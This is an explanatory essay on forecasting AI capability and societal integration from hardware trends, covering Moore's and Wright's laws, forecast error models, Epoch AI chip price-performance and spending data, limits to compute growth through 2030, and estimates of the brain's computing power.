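# Whether hardware trends can forecast AI capability and AI's integration into society

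## What a hardware-based AI forecast consists of

A hardware-based AI forecast is a prediction of when artificial intelligence will reach some level of ability, made by extending the trend in computer hardware until machines look powerful enough, or cheap enough, for the job. Some forecasters extend the trend further to predict when society will run on AI. The hardware trend supplies one term in either calculation, and the forecaster has to measure some of the other terms and guess the rest.

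Grace (2015), in *How AI timelines are estimated*, found that about half of the published analyses she could find extrapolated hardware, usually to something like the human brain. The typical method, as she described it, is to estimate how much computation the brain does, extrapolate the falling price of computing to the year when brain-equivalent hardware becomes "pretty cheap", and add a guess at how much longer the software will take. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, used roughly this method to predict cheap machines with enough power in the 2020s. Grace thought the method "probably produces wildly inaccurate estimates", but that modest research could improve it a good deal. It forecasts only when human-level AI will exist, and doesn't cover how people will come to use it.

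### Hardware, software and compute

Hardware is the physical machinery, including chips, memory and the data centres that house them. Software is the instructions that run on it, which in AI covers both the methods for making a model and the model itself. Compute is the amount of calculation that an AI system uses or has available. Its usual unit is the FLOP, which is one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that people also use "compute" to mean the chips themselves.

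Training, which happens once per model, produces the model. Developers run enormous numbers of examples through a network, and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal connections when it makes mistakes. The most compute-intensive stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Inference is the use of the finished model, for example to plan a trip or debug a program, and it requires additional compute each time. The brain recipe estimates the speed a machine needs while it runs, in FLOP/s, whereas a training forecast concerns total computation, in FLOP, and converting one to the other requires further assumptions. Recent "reasoning" systems make the distinction between training and inference a little less clear, because they give better answers when they use more compute during inference.

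Algorithmic progress is software improvement that lets developers reach the same performance with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates it in two ways: how much the training compute needed for a fixed capability falls over time, and how much capability rises on a fixed compute budget. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the algorithmic improvement since some reference date. According to figures in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), training compute rose roughly 10,000-fold between OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-4. Algorithms improving threefold a year for four years add a further factor of about 80, so effective compute rose roughly 800,000-fold.

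### Three readings of Moore's law

Most of these forecasts start from Moore's law, a name people use for at least three different claims. Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, wrote in 1965 that the number of components on a chip had doubled every year since 1959. He meant chips of the size that gave the lowest manufacturing cost per component. In 1975 he revised his forecast for the component count to a doubling about every two years. According to Tuomi's *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, people at the beginning of the 1990s commonly took the law to mean that the power of a microprocessor doubled every 18 months, and during that decade it became a claim about how much computing power a fixed sum of money buys.

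Tuomi concluded that Moore's Law in its common versions had never been valid, but Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) plots transistor counts from 1970 onwards and finds that they doubled about every two years for half a century. Part of this disagreement is about what the law states. *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm, 2018) describes the name as an industry synonym for continuous reduction in both size and cost, and Tuomi objected to combining the two.

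These readings are not interchangeable. A chip with twice as many transistors may not be twice as fast, and a chip that is twice as fast but costs twice as much offers no more speed per dollar. The price reading is usually the most useful for AI because developers buy chips in the tens of thousands. The compute they get is roughly their budget multiplied by price-performance, the computing speed that one inflation-adjusted dollar buys.

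However it is interpreted, Moore's law is what *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) calls a non-causal model, which extends a trend without a theory of what drives it. The paper considers Moore's law a highly successful model of this kind. But if the causes of the trend change, the past curve may give no warning.

### From chips to society

Getting from that curve to a date for AI in ordinary life takes eight links.

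| Link | What the forecaster needs to know | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware trend | How fast price-performance improves | Measurement of past chips, then extrapolation |
| Spending | How much money goes into compute | Measurement of past budgets, then a guess about investors |
| Algorithmic progress | How fast the compute for a fixed result falls | Indirect estimates from past models, then extrapolation |
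| Required compute | How much compute the target ability takes | Assumption |
| Capability | Whether a system with that much compute really has the ability | Tests for existing systems, assumption for future ones |
| Affordable use | What the system costs per task, against the alternative | Current prices, then assumptions about future systems |
| Adoption | What share of people or firms use AI at all | Surveys and user counts, then extrapolation |
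| Integration | When AI becomes a routine part of how work and institutions run | Scattered indicators, mostly assumption |

The first three links have the best records. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, puts hardware improvement at about 1.5 times a year, growth in spending at 2.5 times and algorithmic progress at 3 times. The product is 11.25, which the paper rounds down to a tenfold annual increase in effective compute. It warns that each factor is uncertain and that the uncertainties compound, but still treats forecasting compute as the tractable half of the problem. The hard half is forecasting how compute turns into capability. Tenfold annual growth yields one step in ability a year if each step needs ten times the effective compute of the one before, whereas progress is explosive if ability grows in proportion to compute.

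The weakest part of the argument is the assumption about how much compute a given capability requires. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main forecasting methods for RAND, an American policy research organisation. (Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers checked and revised it.) Some of these methods predict artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly human-level ability across most kinds of work, by estimating when computers will match the brain. The report says the step from brain-equivalent compute to AGI is "assumed rather than demonstrated". Forecasts that don't use the brain as a benchmark need a similar step. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), which predicts the length of task that AI systems can complete, explicitly assumes that task length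 is a function of effective training compute.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, tries to express most of the chain as equations in *GATE* (2025). The model has three parts. The first turns investment into effective compute, the second turns effective compute into the share of work tasks that AI can perform, and the third turns automation into economic output. Some of that output is reinvested in AI, so disappointing returns would slow the growth of compute. To keep the mathematics manageable, the model leaves out the supply and quality of training data, reduces algorithmic progress to a single number, and holds the list of work tasks fixed. It also assumes that displaced workers either all find other tasks or all leave the labour force permanently. Epoch AI acknowledges these simplifications, and any date the model produces depends on them as well as on the price of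 chips.

Spelling out the links matters because, as Armstrong and Sotala argue, forecasters' real disagreements are over hidden assumptions. Two people can accept the same chart of chip prices and still make forecasts that differ by decades.

### The waiting-time formula

The arithmetic in the middle of the chain is simple. If compute doubles at a steady rate, then after *n* doublings there is 2ⁿ times as much of it. The number of doublings still to come is therefore the base-2 logarithm of the shortfall, and

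years to wait = doubling time × log₂(required compute ÷ present compute)

Suppose the target ability needs 1,000 times the compute now available, or about ten doublings. At Moore's pace of one doubling every two years, that takes about 20 years. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it doubles about every 3.6 months and reaches the target in three years.

The difference between 20 years and three has little to do with chips. At the growth rates given by Genewein and colleagues, hardware improvement alone would take 17 years to close the same 1,000-fold gap. Adding the growth in spending cuts that to a little over five years, and adding algorithmic progress cuts it to just under three. If chips stopped improving while the other two trends continued, closing the gap would take only about seven months longer. This calculation is too simple, since better chips help to attract money and researchers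 need compute to find better algorithms. Still, it shows that a three-year forecast mostly assumes that investors will keep multiplying their spending by two and a half every year and that researchers will keep finding more efficient algorithms.

A forecast from hardware alone is very sensitive to the measured trend. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that price-performance improves by a factor of 1.3 a year, while Genewein and colleagues use 1.5. If a forecast requires a 1,000-fold improvement in price-performance, that difference moves the date by about nine years.

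The formula takes the logarithm of the required compute, which reduces the effect of errors in that estimate. If the true requirement is ten times higher than the forecaster thought, the date slips by between six and seven years if compute doubles every two years, and by one year if it grows tenfold annually. This helps somewhat, since estimates of the brain's computation differ by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). But if an ability needs something other than more compute, the formula cannot predict when it will arrive.

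The forecaster also has to decide whose compute counts as "present". Grace pointed out that many estimates give the date when human-level hardware will cost $1,000, a price so low that somebody would surely build the AI. But people would be just as eager to build it at $1 million, and she estimated that hardware would reach that price around fifteen years earlier. The formula gives the same difference if price-performance doubles every 18 months.

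A forecaster can also mistakenly count algorithmic progress twice, by including it in the formula both as growth in present compute and as a fall in required compute. The formula needs only one of these, and either gives the same date.

### Capability, deployment and social change

If the formula gives 2030, that date could refer to any of three events that Sarma and colleagues separate but forecasters often treat as one. A capability exists when a system can first do a task, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when people have that capability in widely used products or in their ordinary workflow. Social change begins when there are large-scale effects on, for instance, productivity or the labour market. An AI researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right, because they are dating different events.

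The gaps between the events can be long. Sarma and colleagues cite research on the electrification of American factories, where sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption. They doubt that AI must repeat this, since software spreads over the internet almost at once and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Their argument is reasonable for adoption but applies less to integration, because a firm may need years to reorganise its work around AI, even if its staff can open accounts in a minute.

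Medical diagnosis illustrates the difference between capability, deployment and social change. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which draws on evidence published before December 2025, AI systems can hold a diagnostic conversation with a patient and list likely conditions, and in some simulated settings they are more accurate than human physicians. In that limited sense the capability exists. The same report judged the systems too unreliable and inconsistent for real clinics, and it describes a general "evaluation gap", in which test results do not reliably predict how useful a system will be in practice. Deployment would mean that doctors at a local practice used such a system with real patients. Social change would take longer still: perhaps medical schools would train people for different jobs, or most patients would see a doctor only after using the system. Cheaper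 compute lowers the price of each consultation, but it does not determine how regulators will test the system or who is liable when it misses a tumour.

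## How hardware trends are measured and projected

Hardware projections start from records of past chips, which are often short. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) asked how many components a chip should hold to minimize the cost of each one. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and packaging, but past a certain number, so many chips are faulty that the cost per component rises again. In 1965, the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. Moore expected this number to reach about 1,000 by 1970, at a tenth of the cost per component, and 65,000 by 1975. The roboticist Rodney Brooks notes in *The End of Moore's Law* that the graph behind this forecast contained only four integrated circuits, from 1962 to 1965, with 8, 16, 32 and 64 components. Moore extended this three-year trend by ten years, and it held over that period.

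### From smaller transistors to parallel chips

Ten years later, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) split the growth into its causes. The component count had risen about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, or 640 together. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", which mostly meant filling space that earlier designs had wasted on insulation and wiring. He expected chips to keep growing and lines to keep shrinking, but he thought designers could gain at most another factor of four from wasted space.

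Moore's slower forecast of a doubling about every two years follows quite closely from this breakdown, since larger chips and finer lines alone had produced a doubling about every 21 months. The Computer History Museum's *1965* also attributes the slower forecast to his newer data, which included more microprocessors, a less dense type of chip than memory. Moore had a rough theory of the trend's causes in 1975, and it improved his forecast, although Armstrong and Sotala classed Moore's law as a trend without such a theory. Over ten years, doubling every year gives a result 32 times as large as doubling every two years.

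For several decades smaller transistors were also faster. Moore noted in 1965 that a shrunken circuit can run at higher speed for the same power per unit area, and in 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out the rule that engineers now call Dennard scaling. If a manufacturer multiplies every length in a transistor, and its voltage, by 0.7, the transistor takes up half the area, so twice as many fit on the chip, and each one switches about 1.4 times as fast. Each transistor's power, which is proportional to capacitance × voltage² × frequency, falls by about half (0.7 × 0.5 × 1.4 ≈ 0.5). Because power and area both halve, the heat per square millimetre stays the same, and the chip does about 2.8 times as much switching per second without running hotter.

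In the mid-2000s, chip manufacturers had to stop cutting the voltage with each generation, because at very low voltages transistors leak current even when they are off. Without further cuts, faster, denser chips would have overheated. According to an article in the magazine Asterisk, clock speeds have been flat since 2004.

Designers then put several processors, or cores, on one chip, which raised the total number of operations per second but did not make a simple program run faster. Graphics processing units (GPUs) take this much further, with a great many small units that multiply and add streams of numbers at once. Their makers built them for video games, but they turned out to suit neural networks very well. Google and others later designed chips specifically for neural networks. These chips also keep fewer digits of each number, because neural networks tolerate low precision and shorter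 numbers take less circuitry to multiply and less time to move.

Brooks objects to charts that add GPUs to the end of an older series of ordinary processors. The curve continues only because the chartmaker has changed what it measures, which he calls "a bit of a sleight of hand". The objection is weaker for AI forecasts, because training a neural network consists largely of the arithmetic that GPUs do well. But some gains in GPU performance are hard to repeat. For example, designers can gain speed by going from 32-bit numbers to 16, 8 and 4 bits, but they can't go much lower.

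### Fitting the line

A quantity that grows by the same percentage every year makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. To find the rate, the forecaster takes the logarithm of the cost in each year and fits

log(cost) = a + μ × year

where μ is the slope. If μ is −0.5, using natural logarithms, the cost falls by 39% a year and halves about every 17 months. The projection is simply the line continued to the right.

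The horizontal axis doesn't have to be time. In 1936 Theodore Wright, who studied the cost of building aeroplanes, proposed that the cost of a unit falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Wright's law is also a straight line, with logarithms on both axes:

log(cost) = a − b × log(cumulative production)

Under Wright's law, a product's cost falls as cumulative production grows, which forecasters often interpret as learning by doing. If production stops, the cost stops falling. The generalised form of Moore's law instead makes cost depend only on the date.

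Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested Wright's law, Moore's law and four other formulas on 62 technologies, including beer, aluminium, transistors and solar panels. They used hindcasting, which means fitting each formula to data up to a past date and comparing its forecasts with what came later. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it. Forecasts from the remaining formulas became less accurate further into the future, and the square root of the logarithmic error grew by about 2.5% a year. Errors varied about ten times more between technologies than between formulas.

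The two laws perform alike because production also tends to grow exponentially, so a chart against cumulative production has much the same shape as a chart against time. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues showed in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) that Wright's law can do much better only if the growth of production fluctuates a great deal, which it rarely did in their data on 51 products. When they tested Wright's law, they also used the true figures for future production, which a real forecaster would have to guess.

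The choice between Wright's law and Moore's law may matter for AI chips, because their production has surged. Under Wright's law, the surge should make their cost fall faster, while under Moore's law it should make no difference. A correlation between production and cost can't show which law is right by itself, since falling prices also lead people to buy more.

### How far wrong such forecasts go

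A fitted line gives a single number for each future year and no idea of how much to trust it. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, supplied the missing error bars. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it moves by its average amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. The forecast starts from the latest price, and the estimated slope depends only on the first and last prices in the record. In the simplest version, if the size of the shocks is known,

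expected squared error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes in the record. The τ stands for shocks that have yet to happen. The τ²/m comes from uncertainty about the true slope, and it becomes the larger part as soon as the forecaster looks further ahead than the record reaches back.

Farmer and Lafond tested the method on 53 technologies by making 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each from six years of data. The errors grew with the forecast horizon τ as expected, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the formula predicts, because a year of unusually fast progress tends to follow another. Once they adjusted for this, the method described the errors well.

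Transistors illustrate the size of these errors. Their price fell by an average of 39% a year over 38 years, with a typical shock of 0.24 on the logarithmic scale. With those figures, Farmer and Lafond's corrected formula gives a ten-year forecast a typical error of about a factor of three in either direction. Because transistors improved so fast, an error of that size moves the date of a given price by only a little over two years.

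Fast-improving technologies have larger shocks. The typical yearly shock was 0.38 for DRAM, the standard kind of computer memory, and 0.06 for the plastic PVC. But DRAM also got cheaper about six times as fast as PVC, so a typical shock amounts to roughly ten months of progress for both. Forecasting a date is therefore about as hard for fast-improving technologies as for slow ones.

These results involve some selection, because Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 with a statistically significant improvement. This excluded nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. They also found signs that progress more than 11 years ahead was slightly slower than forecast. People extrapolate trends in AI chips because the chips have improved quickly, so they should also expect progress to be slightly slower than forecast.

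### What a dollar has bought since 2023

In 2026 Epoch AI measured the price-performance of the AI chips that companies bought from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. For each quarter, it divided the total peak performance of all the chips sold, across 24 chip models, by the amount spent on them in constant 2025 dollars. It defined performance as operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long shows no gain, so lower precision cannot inflate the trend.

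A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the 12 price-performance figures gives growth of 49% a year (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%), or a doubling every 1.7 years. But price-performance rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled each year.

The jump came from buyers switching to newer chips. A given chip's price-performance changes little after launch, so the average rises when spending shifts to a new generation. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the GB200 and GB300, went from no purchases in the third quarter of 2024 to about 79% of spending by the last quarter of 2025. Once nearly all buyers have switched, the average can rise little further until the next generation arrives.

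The choice of period therefore has a huge effect on any extrapolation:

| Record | Growth in price-performance | Years to a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to mid-2024 | 6% a year | about 40 |
| Mid-2024 to end of 2025 | roughly 100% a year | about 3 |
| All 12 quarters | 49% a year | about 6 |
| GPUs released 2006–2021 | about 33% a year | about 8 |

The last row comes from an older Epoch AI study of 470 GPU models, which found a doubling about every 2.5 years. The study counted only 32-bit arithmetic, so it missed much of the gain from specialised units that work at lower precision. It also weighted every model equally, regardless of sales. The earlier estimates it reviewed gave doubling times from 1.5 to 4.4 years.

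A longer comparison suggests that 49% is not just a product of the Blackwell jump. Nvidia's GB300 gives about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 did in 2016, which also works out at around 49% a year. But the confidence interval describes the fit to three years of data, and a forecast to 2030 needs a much wider one. If progress in AI chips is as erratic as Farmer and Lafond found it to be in other technologies improving at that speed, their simple formula turns a projected sevenfold gain between the end of 2025 and the end of 2030 into a range from about twofold to 25-fold, and that covers only one standard deviation either way. The calculation is rough because it assumes shocks of the same size as in other technologies, but it gives a fair idea of how uncertain a forecast based on 12 quarters of data is.

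The price data have weaknesses too. Epoch AI used the peak speeds on manufacturers' specification sheets, which real workloads rarely reach. It priced Google's and Amazon's own chips at what those companies pay their manufacturing partners, which makes the chips look cheaper than they would be to an outside buyer. It also measured the price of chips, not the price of AI output.

### How much of the trend is money

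The compute used to train frontier language models, the most advanced of their time, has grown much faster than the price-performance of chips. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth in compute at 5 times a year since 2020. Training costs rise by 3.5 times a year, and chip price-performance improves by about 1.49 times. Multiplying these two rates gives 5.2, which roughly matches the growth in compute.

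Because growth rates multiply, their contributions are best compared using logarithms. The logarithm of 1.49, the growth factor from better chips, is about a quarter of the logarithm of 5, the growth factor for training compute. Better chips therefore account for about a quarter of the growth in training compute. Most of what people call the hardware trend comes from developers spending more money on more chips and longer training runs.

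The training figure starts in 2020, but the price-performance figure starts in 2023. If price-performance improved by 33% a year, as in the older GPU study, the chips' share would be closer to a sixth. Epoch AI's sales data allow a check over a single period. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, quarterly spending on AI chips rose about 16-fold and performance per dollar about 2.5-fold. The chips' share of total growth is again a quarter, this time for the whole industry's purchases.

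The split between higher spending and better chips varied from year to year, though. The quarterly figures add up to chip spending of about $39 billion in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025. In 2024 spending tripled while the average dollar bought only 23% more performance, so higher spending accounted for about 85% of the growth in compute sold. In 2025 spending rose by a factor of 1.6 and the average dollar bought 91% more performance, so better chips accounted for more than half of the growth. A forecaster who assumes a fixed split will probably be wrong in any particular year.

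### Whether the growth can last to 2030

Epoch AI expects the trends in training compute, cost and data centres to continue through 2030. Shortages of chips, memory, power or money could each prevent this, and the evidence for each differs a good deal.

Engineers have long predicted, with good physical arguments, that chips would stop improving. Brooks noted that 5-nanometre features are only about 20 silicon atoms wide, and compared a transistor to a pile of sand that designers had halved until one grain was left. The Asterisk article, published soon after the release of OpenAI's GPT-4, predicted that by around 2030 transistors would be so small that random heat could switch them on and off, and light could no longer draw finer patterns. It also reported that the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011.

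Yet the price-performance of GPUs kept doubling about every two and a half years after 2011, and it seems to have improved faster since 2023. Transistor cost is evidently a limited guide to the price-performance of AI chips, because designers also found many gains in how they arrange and use transistors. The article itself projected that stacking transistors in layers could raise density at least tenfold by 2030. Prices may also have room to fall. Epoch AI attributes the low average price-performance partly to Nvidia's margins, and Google's TPU v6e, at cost, gives about two and a half times as much performance per dollar as the average chip sold at the end of 2025. Competition could pass some of this difference on to buyers as a one-time gain.

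Hardware progress could still slow. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* describes evidence that S-curves fit the growth of many technologies, with progress slowing as each one matures. The early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so a long record of exponential growth is weak evidence that a slowdown is far off.

Memory shows why confident predictions of hardware limits deserve caution. Asterisk reported that over 20 years chips had become 90,000 times faster at arithmetic, while the rate at which DRAM could supply them with data had risen only 30-fold. By the article's calculation, if memory kept to that pace and developers did not let the time spent moving data more than double, training compute could grow by no more than 3 times by 2030. At Epoch AI's rate of 5 times a year, compute passed that bound within a year. The article had listed ways around the limit,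 including stacked memory and algorithms that fetch data less often, and developers used both. However, stacked memory is hard to cool and much more expensive than ordinary DRAM (the article gave $120 per gigabyte at the top end, against about $3). So far, memory constraints have made compute growth more expensive but have not stopped it.

Computing power depends on data centre construction as well as on chips. According to *Trends in AI*, the largest data centres are approaching a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes, and developers can build one of that size in about two years. This supports the case that the training trend will continue, because a site started in 2028 could be running by 2030. But the largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, and Meta expects its Hyperion site to have the capacity of 3.7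 million by January 2028. The capacity of the largest single site would therefore grow a little over 2 times a year, well short of the training trend's 5 times a year. To keep that trend going, developers would have to run each training job for longer, give it a larger part of a site, or spread it over several sites.

Energy efficiency will probably not improve fast enough to offset the growth in compute. The older Epoch AI study cites an estimate that GPUs double their operations per watt every three to four years. If that rate still held and the compute sold each year kept growing 2.5-fold annually, as it has recently, each year's new chips would need twice as much electricity as the previous year's. The estimate predates today's AI chips and may well understate how fast their efficiency is improving.

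The supply of new compute sets a firmer limit. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, and since 2024 it has grown by about 2.5 times a year. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows by 5 times a year, its share of the new supply doubles annually and is 16 times as large after four years. That is possible if the share is small today, but it can't continue for long, particularly since developers also need chips to serve users and run experiments.

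Growth in chip spending is the part of the trend most likely to slow, and sales data show that it already has. If spending kept tripling every year, as it did in 2024, it would pass $50 trillion in 2030, close to half of what the world economy now produces. At the slower pace of 2025, it would reach about $2.3 trillion. That is possible, but buyers would have to earn the money back from AI services, and the figure leaves out buildings, power and staff.

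There is therefore a fairly good case that the price-performance trend will continue to 2030, though with wide error bars, and a much weaker case that training compute will keep growing 5 times a year. Growth nearer 2.5 times a year looks easier to sustain. At that rate, compute would grow about 39-fold in four years instead of 625-fold, and a 1,000-fold increase would take seven and a half years instead of a little over four. How much that would delay new abilities depends on how closely ability follows compute. A fall in spending might also slow improvement in the chips, because under Wright's law they improve as manufacturers make more of them. So a forecaster who lowers the growth of spending but leaves price-performance improving at 49% a year may still be too optimistic.

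## Estimating the hardware needed to match a human brain

Forecasters can use a hardware trend to predict a date only if they know how much computing power is needed. The traditional answer is as much as a human brain has. The roboticist Hans Moravec made the best-known estimate of the brain's computing power in his 1998 paper. He measured it in millions of instructions per second (MIPS), where an instruction is one elementary step of a program, such as adding two numbers.

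### From the retina to the whole brain

Nobody could write a program that does everything a brain does, so Moravec started with a part that engineers could already imitate. The retina is a thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It sends its results to the rest of the brain along about a million nerve fibres, and each fibre reports edges or movement in one small patch of the image. Moravec reckoned that the retina processes about ten images a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina takes

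1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

He then scaled this up by volume. The brain is roughly 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

The scaling assumes that a piece of brain does about as much computing as a piece of retina of the same size. Moravec's only argument for this in his 2000 essay *Ripples and Puddles* was that neurons elsewhere seem to do about as much work as those in the visual system. The estimate also assumes very efficient software. It allows each of 100 billion neurons 1,000 instructions per second, which Moravec thought was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. He had in mind programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

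Even the ratio of the brain's size to the retina's is uncertain. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) collects measurements of this ratio ranging from 4,000 to 100,000. Moravec's ratio is at the top of that range.

Moravec checked his estimate against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and chess programs on ordinary computers used about 16,000 instructions per position. Multiplying these gives about 3 million MIPS, or one thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which would make the two about equal, as they were. But this is weak support, because nobody had measured how much of his brainpower Kasparov used for chess. If the brain figure had been ten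 times higher, one three-hundredth might have seemed just as plausible.

### The $1,000 brain

In 1998 the largest supercomputers could do a few million MIPS and cost tens of millions of dollars. Moravec expected their successors to be powerful enough to match a human brain within a decade, but he didn't think anyone would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when people were plentiful. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only when they cost less than humans, which he put at about $1,000 for the "brain".

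By Moravec's figures, the computing power that a given sum buys doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months by the late 1990s. Personal computers had reached just over 100 MIPS in 1997, according to his *Power and Presence* (1998). That was about a millionth of the brain's estimated computing power, a gap of 20 doublings. Doubling every 12 months would close the gap in 2017, and doubling every 18 months would close it in 2027. Moravec predicted that cheap machines with enough power would appear in the 2020s.

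The journal also published Moravec's exchanges with readers as *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson and others, 1998). One reader, David Villa, asked why nobody would pay $20 million for a machine with human-level intelligence, if only to prove that it was possible. Moravec replied that it would cost at least hundreds of millions, and that too few people believed AI would pay off. His second reason no longer holds, since companies spent about $196 billion on AI chips in 2025. Grace noted that the choice of price also affects the date. A buyer with $20 million reaches any given target about 14 doublings sooner than a buyer with $1,000.

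### Sandberg's objection

Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, argued in the peer commentary that the retina might not be representative. It is highly optimised, its wiring is fairly uniform, and it has to be flat to work. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is a dense three-dimensional network that might do much more computing in the same space.

Sandberg also preferred to compare numbers of neurons rather than volumes. By his count, the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. He concluded that Moravec's figure might be one or two orders of magnitude too small. But multiplying the retina's 1,000 MIPS by this ratio gives only 1 to 10 million MIPS, which implies that Moravec's figure is too large.

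His better argument for a higher figure used the cortex instead of the retina. He divided the cortex into about 100 million columns, small groups of neurons that he treated as single units. If each column connects to about 1% of the others, there are 10¹⁴ links. If each link carries 100 signals per second and each signal takes one instruction to handle, a computer would need 10¹⁶ instructions per second. This is 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's estimate.

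Moravec defended the use of volume by arguing that evolution can produce one large neuron as easily as two small ones, using the same energy and materials. He therefore expected evolution to get the most computing out of each unit of volume, whatever the number of neurons. He accepted that the retina was untypical, but said the error could go either way. Evolution may have packed more computing into the retina than into other tissue, because vision is so important and the retina has to be so thin. But the rest of the brain doesn't have to be transparent, so evolution may have found better designs there.

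He also objected to counting signals, because the same number of signals can produce very different amounts of useful computation. This is a reasonable criticism of Sandberg's figure, which depends on the guess that each signal is worth one instruction, but it doesn't make the retina more representative of the brain.

### What a hundredfold error does to the date

A hundredfold increase in the requirement adds about 6.6 doublings (log₂ 100) to the wait. That is between six and seven years if computing power doubles every 12 months, and about ten years if it doubles every 18 months. Moravec equated a hundredfold gain in computer power with "about a seven year advantage". Sandberg's estimate would therefore have moved the forecast from the 2020s to the 2030s.

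Errors in the brain estimate matter more when hardware improves slowly. Epoch AI measured improvement of 49% a year for AI chips between 2023 and 2025, and at that rate hardware takes between 11 and 12 years to make up for a hundredfold error. At the 33% a year in Epoch's older study of GPUs, it takes about 16 years.

### Kurzweil's and Carlsmith's estimates

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil has published several estimates, which Carlsmith reviews. In 1999 Kurzweil multiplied 100 trillion connections between neurons by 200 calculations per second and got 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In 2005 he extrapolated from a program that locates sounds, which gave 10¹⁴, and from a simulation of a small part of the cerebellum, which gave 10¹⁵. He also gave an upper bound of 10¹⁹ for a simulation detailed enough to capture someone's personality. These estimates differ by a factor of up to 100,000.

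Carlsmith wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation now called Coefficient Giving. He consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods. He gave the most weight to the mechanistic method, which adds up the computing needed to model the brain's signals. The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another. Carlsmith estimated that each synapse receives a signal between 0.1 and 1 times a second on average, which makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second across the brain. In the simplest model, a signal raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a set amount, which a computer can represent with one addition, or 1 FLOP. Allowing up to 100 FLOP per signal for learning and other complications gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Working out when each neuron fires requires additional computing power in about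 the same range.

His functional method, like Moravec's, scaled up from a part of the brain that machines can already imitate. Carlsmith repeated the retina calculation with recent neural networks that predict the retina's output signals. These networks need 10 million to 100 million FLOP/s for each nerve fibre, whereas Moravec had allowed 1,000 instructions per second. Scaling them up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith treated this as weak evidence, because the networks may be much larger than they need to be, and predicting exact signals is a different task from finding edges. But Moravec's calculation was incomplete, since the retina also anticipates motion and adapts to changes in light.

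The limit method derives an upper bound from physics. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and the brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. An ordinary operation on 8-bit numbers erases at least 8 bits, so the upper bound is about 10²¹ FLOP/s. This would be a strict limit only if the brain's operations resembled a computer's, and they may not. Still, several of the physicists and other experts Carlsmith consulted thought the true requirement was well below it.

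He discussed the communication method only briefly. It compares how fast information moves around the brain with how fast it moves around computers of known speed. The research group AI Impacts used it to get roughly 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software. He estimated a chance of under 10% that a computer would need more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. The table shows how far each figure would move Moravec's date if computing power doubled every 12 to 18 months. It treats all the units as equal, which is only roughly true.

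| Estimate | Basis | Operations per second | Delay compared with Moravec's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | Retina, scaled by volume | 10¹⁴ | none |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | More likely than not enough | 10¹⁵ | 3 to 5 years |
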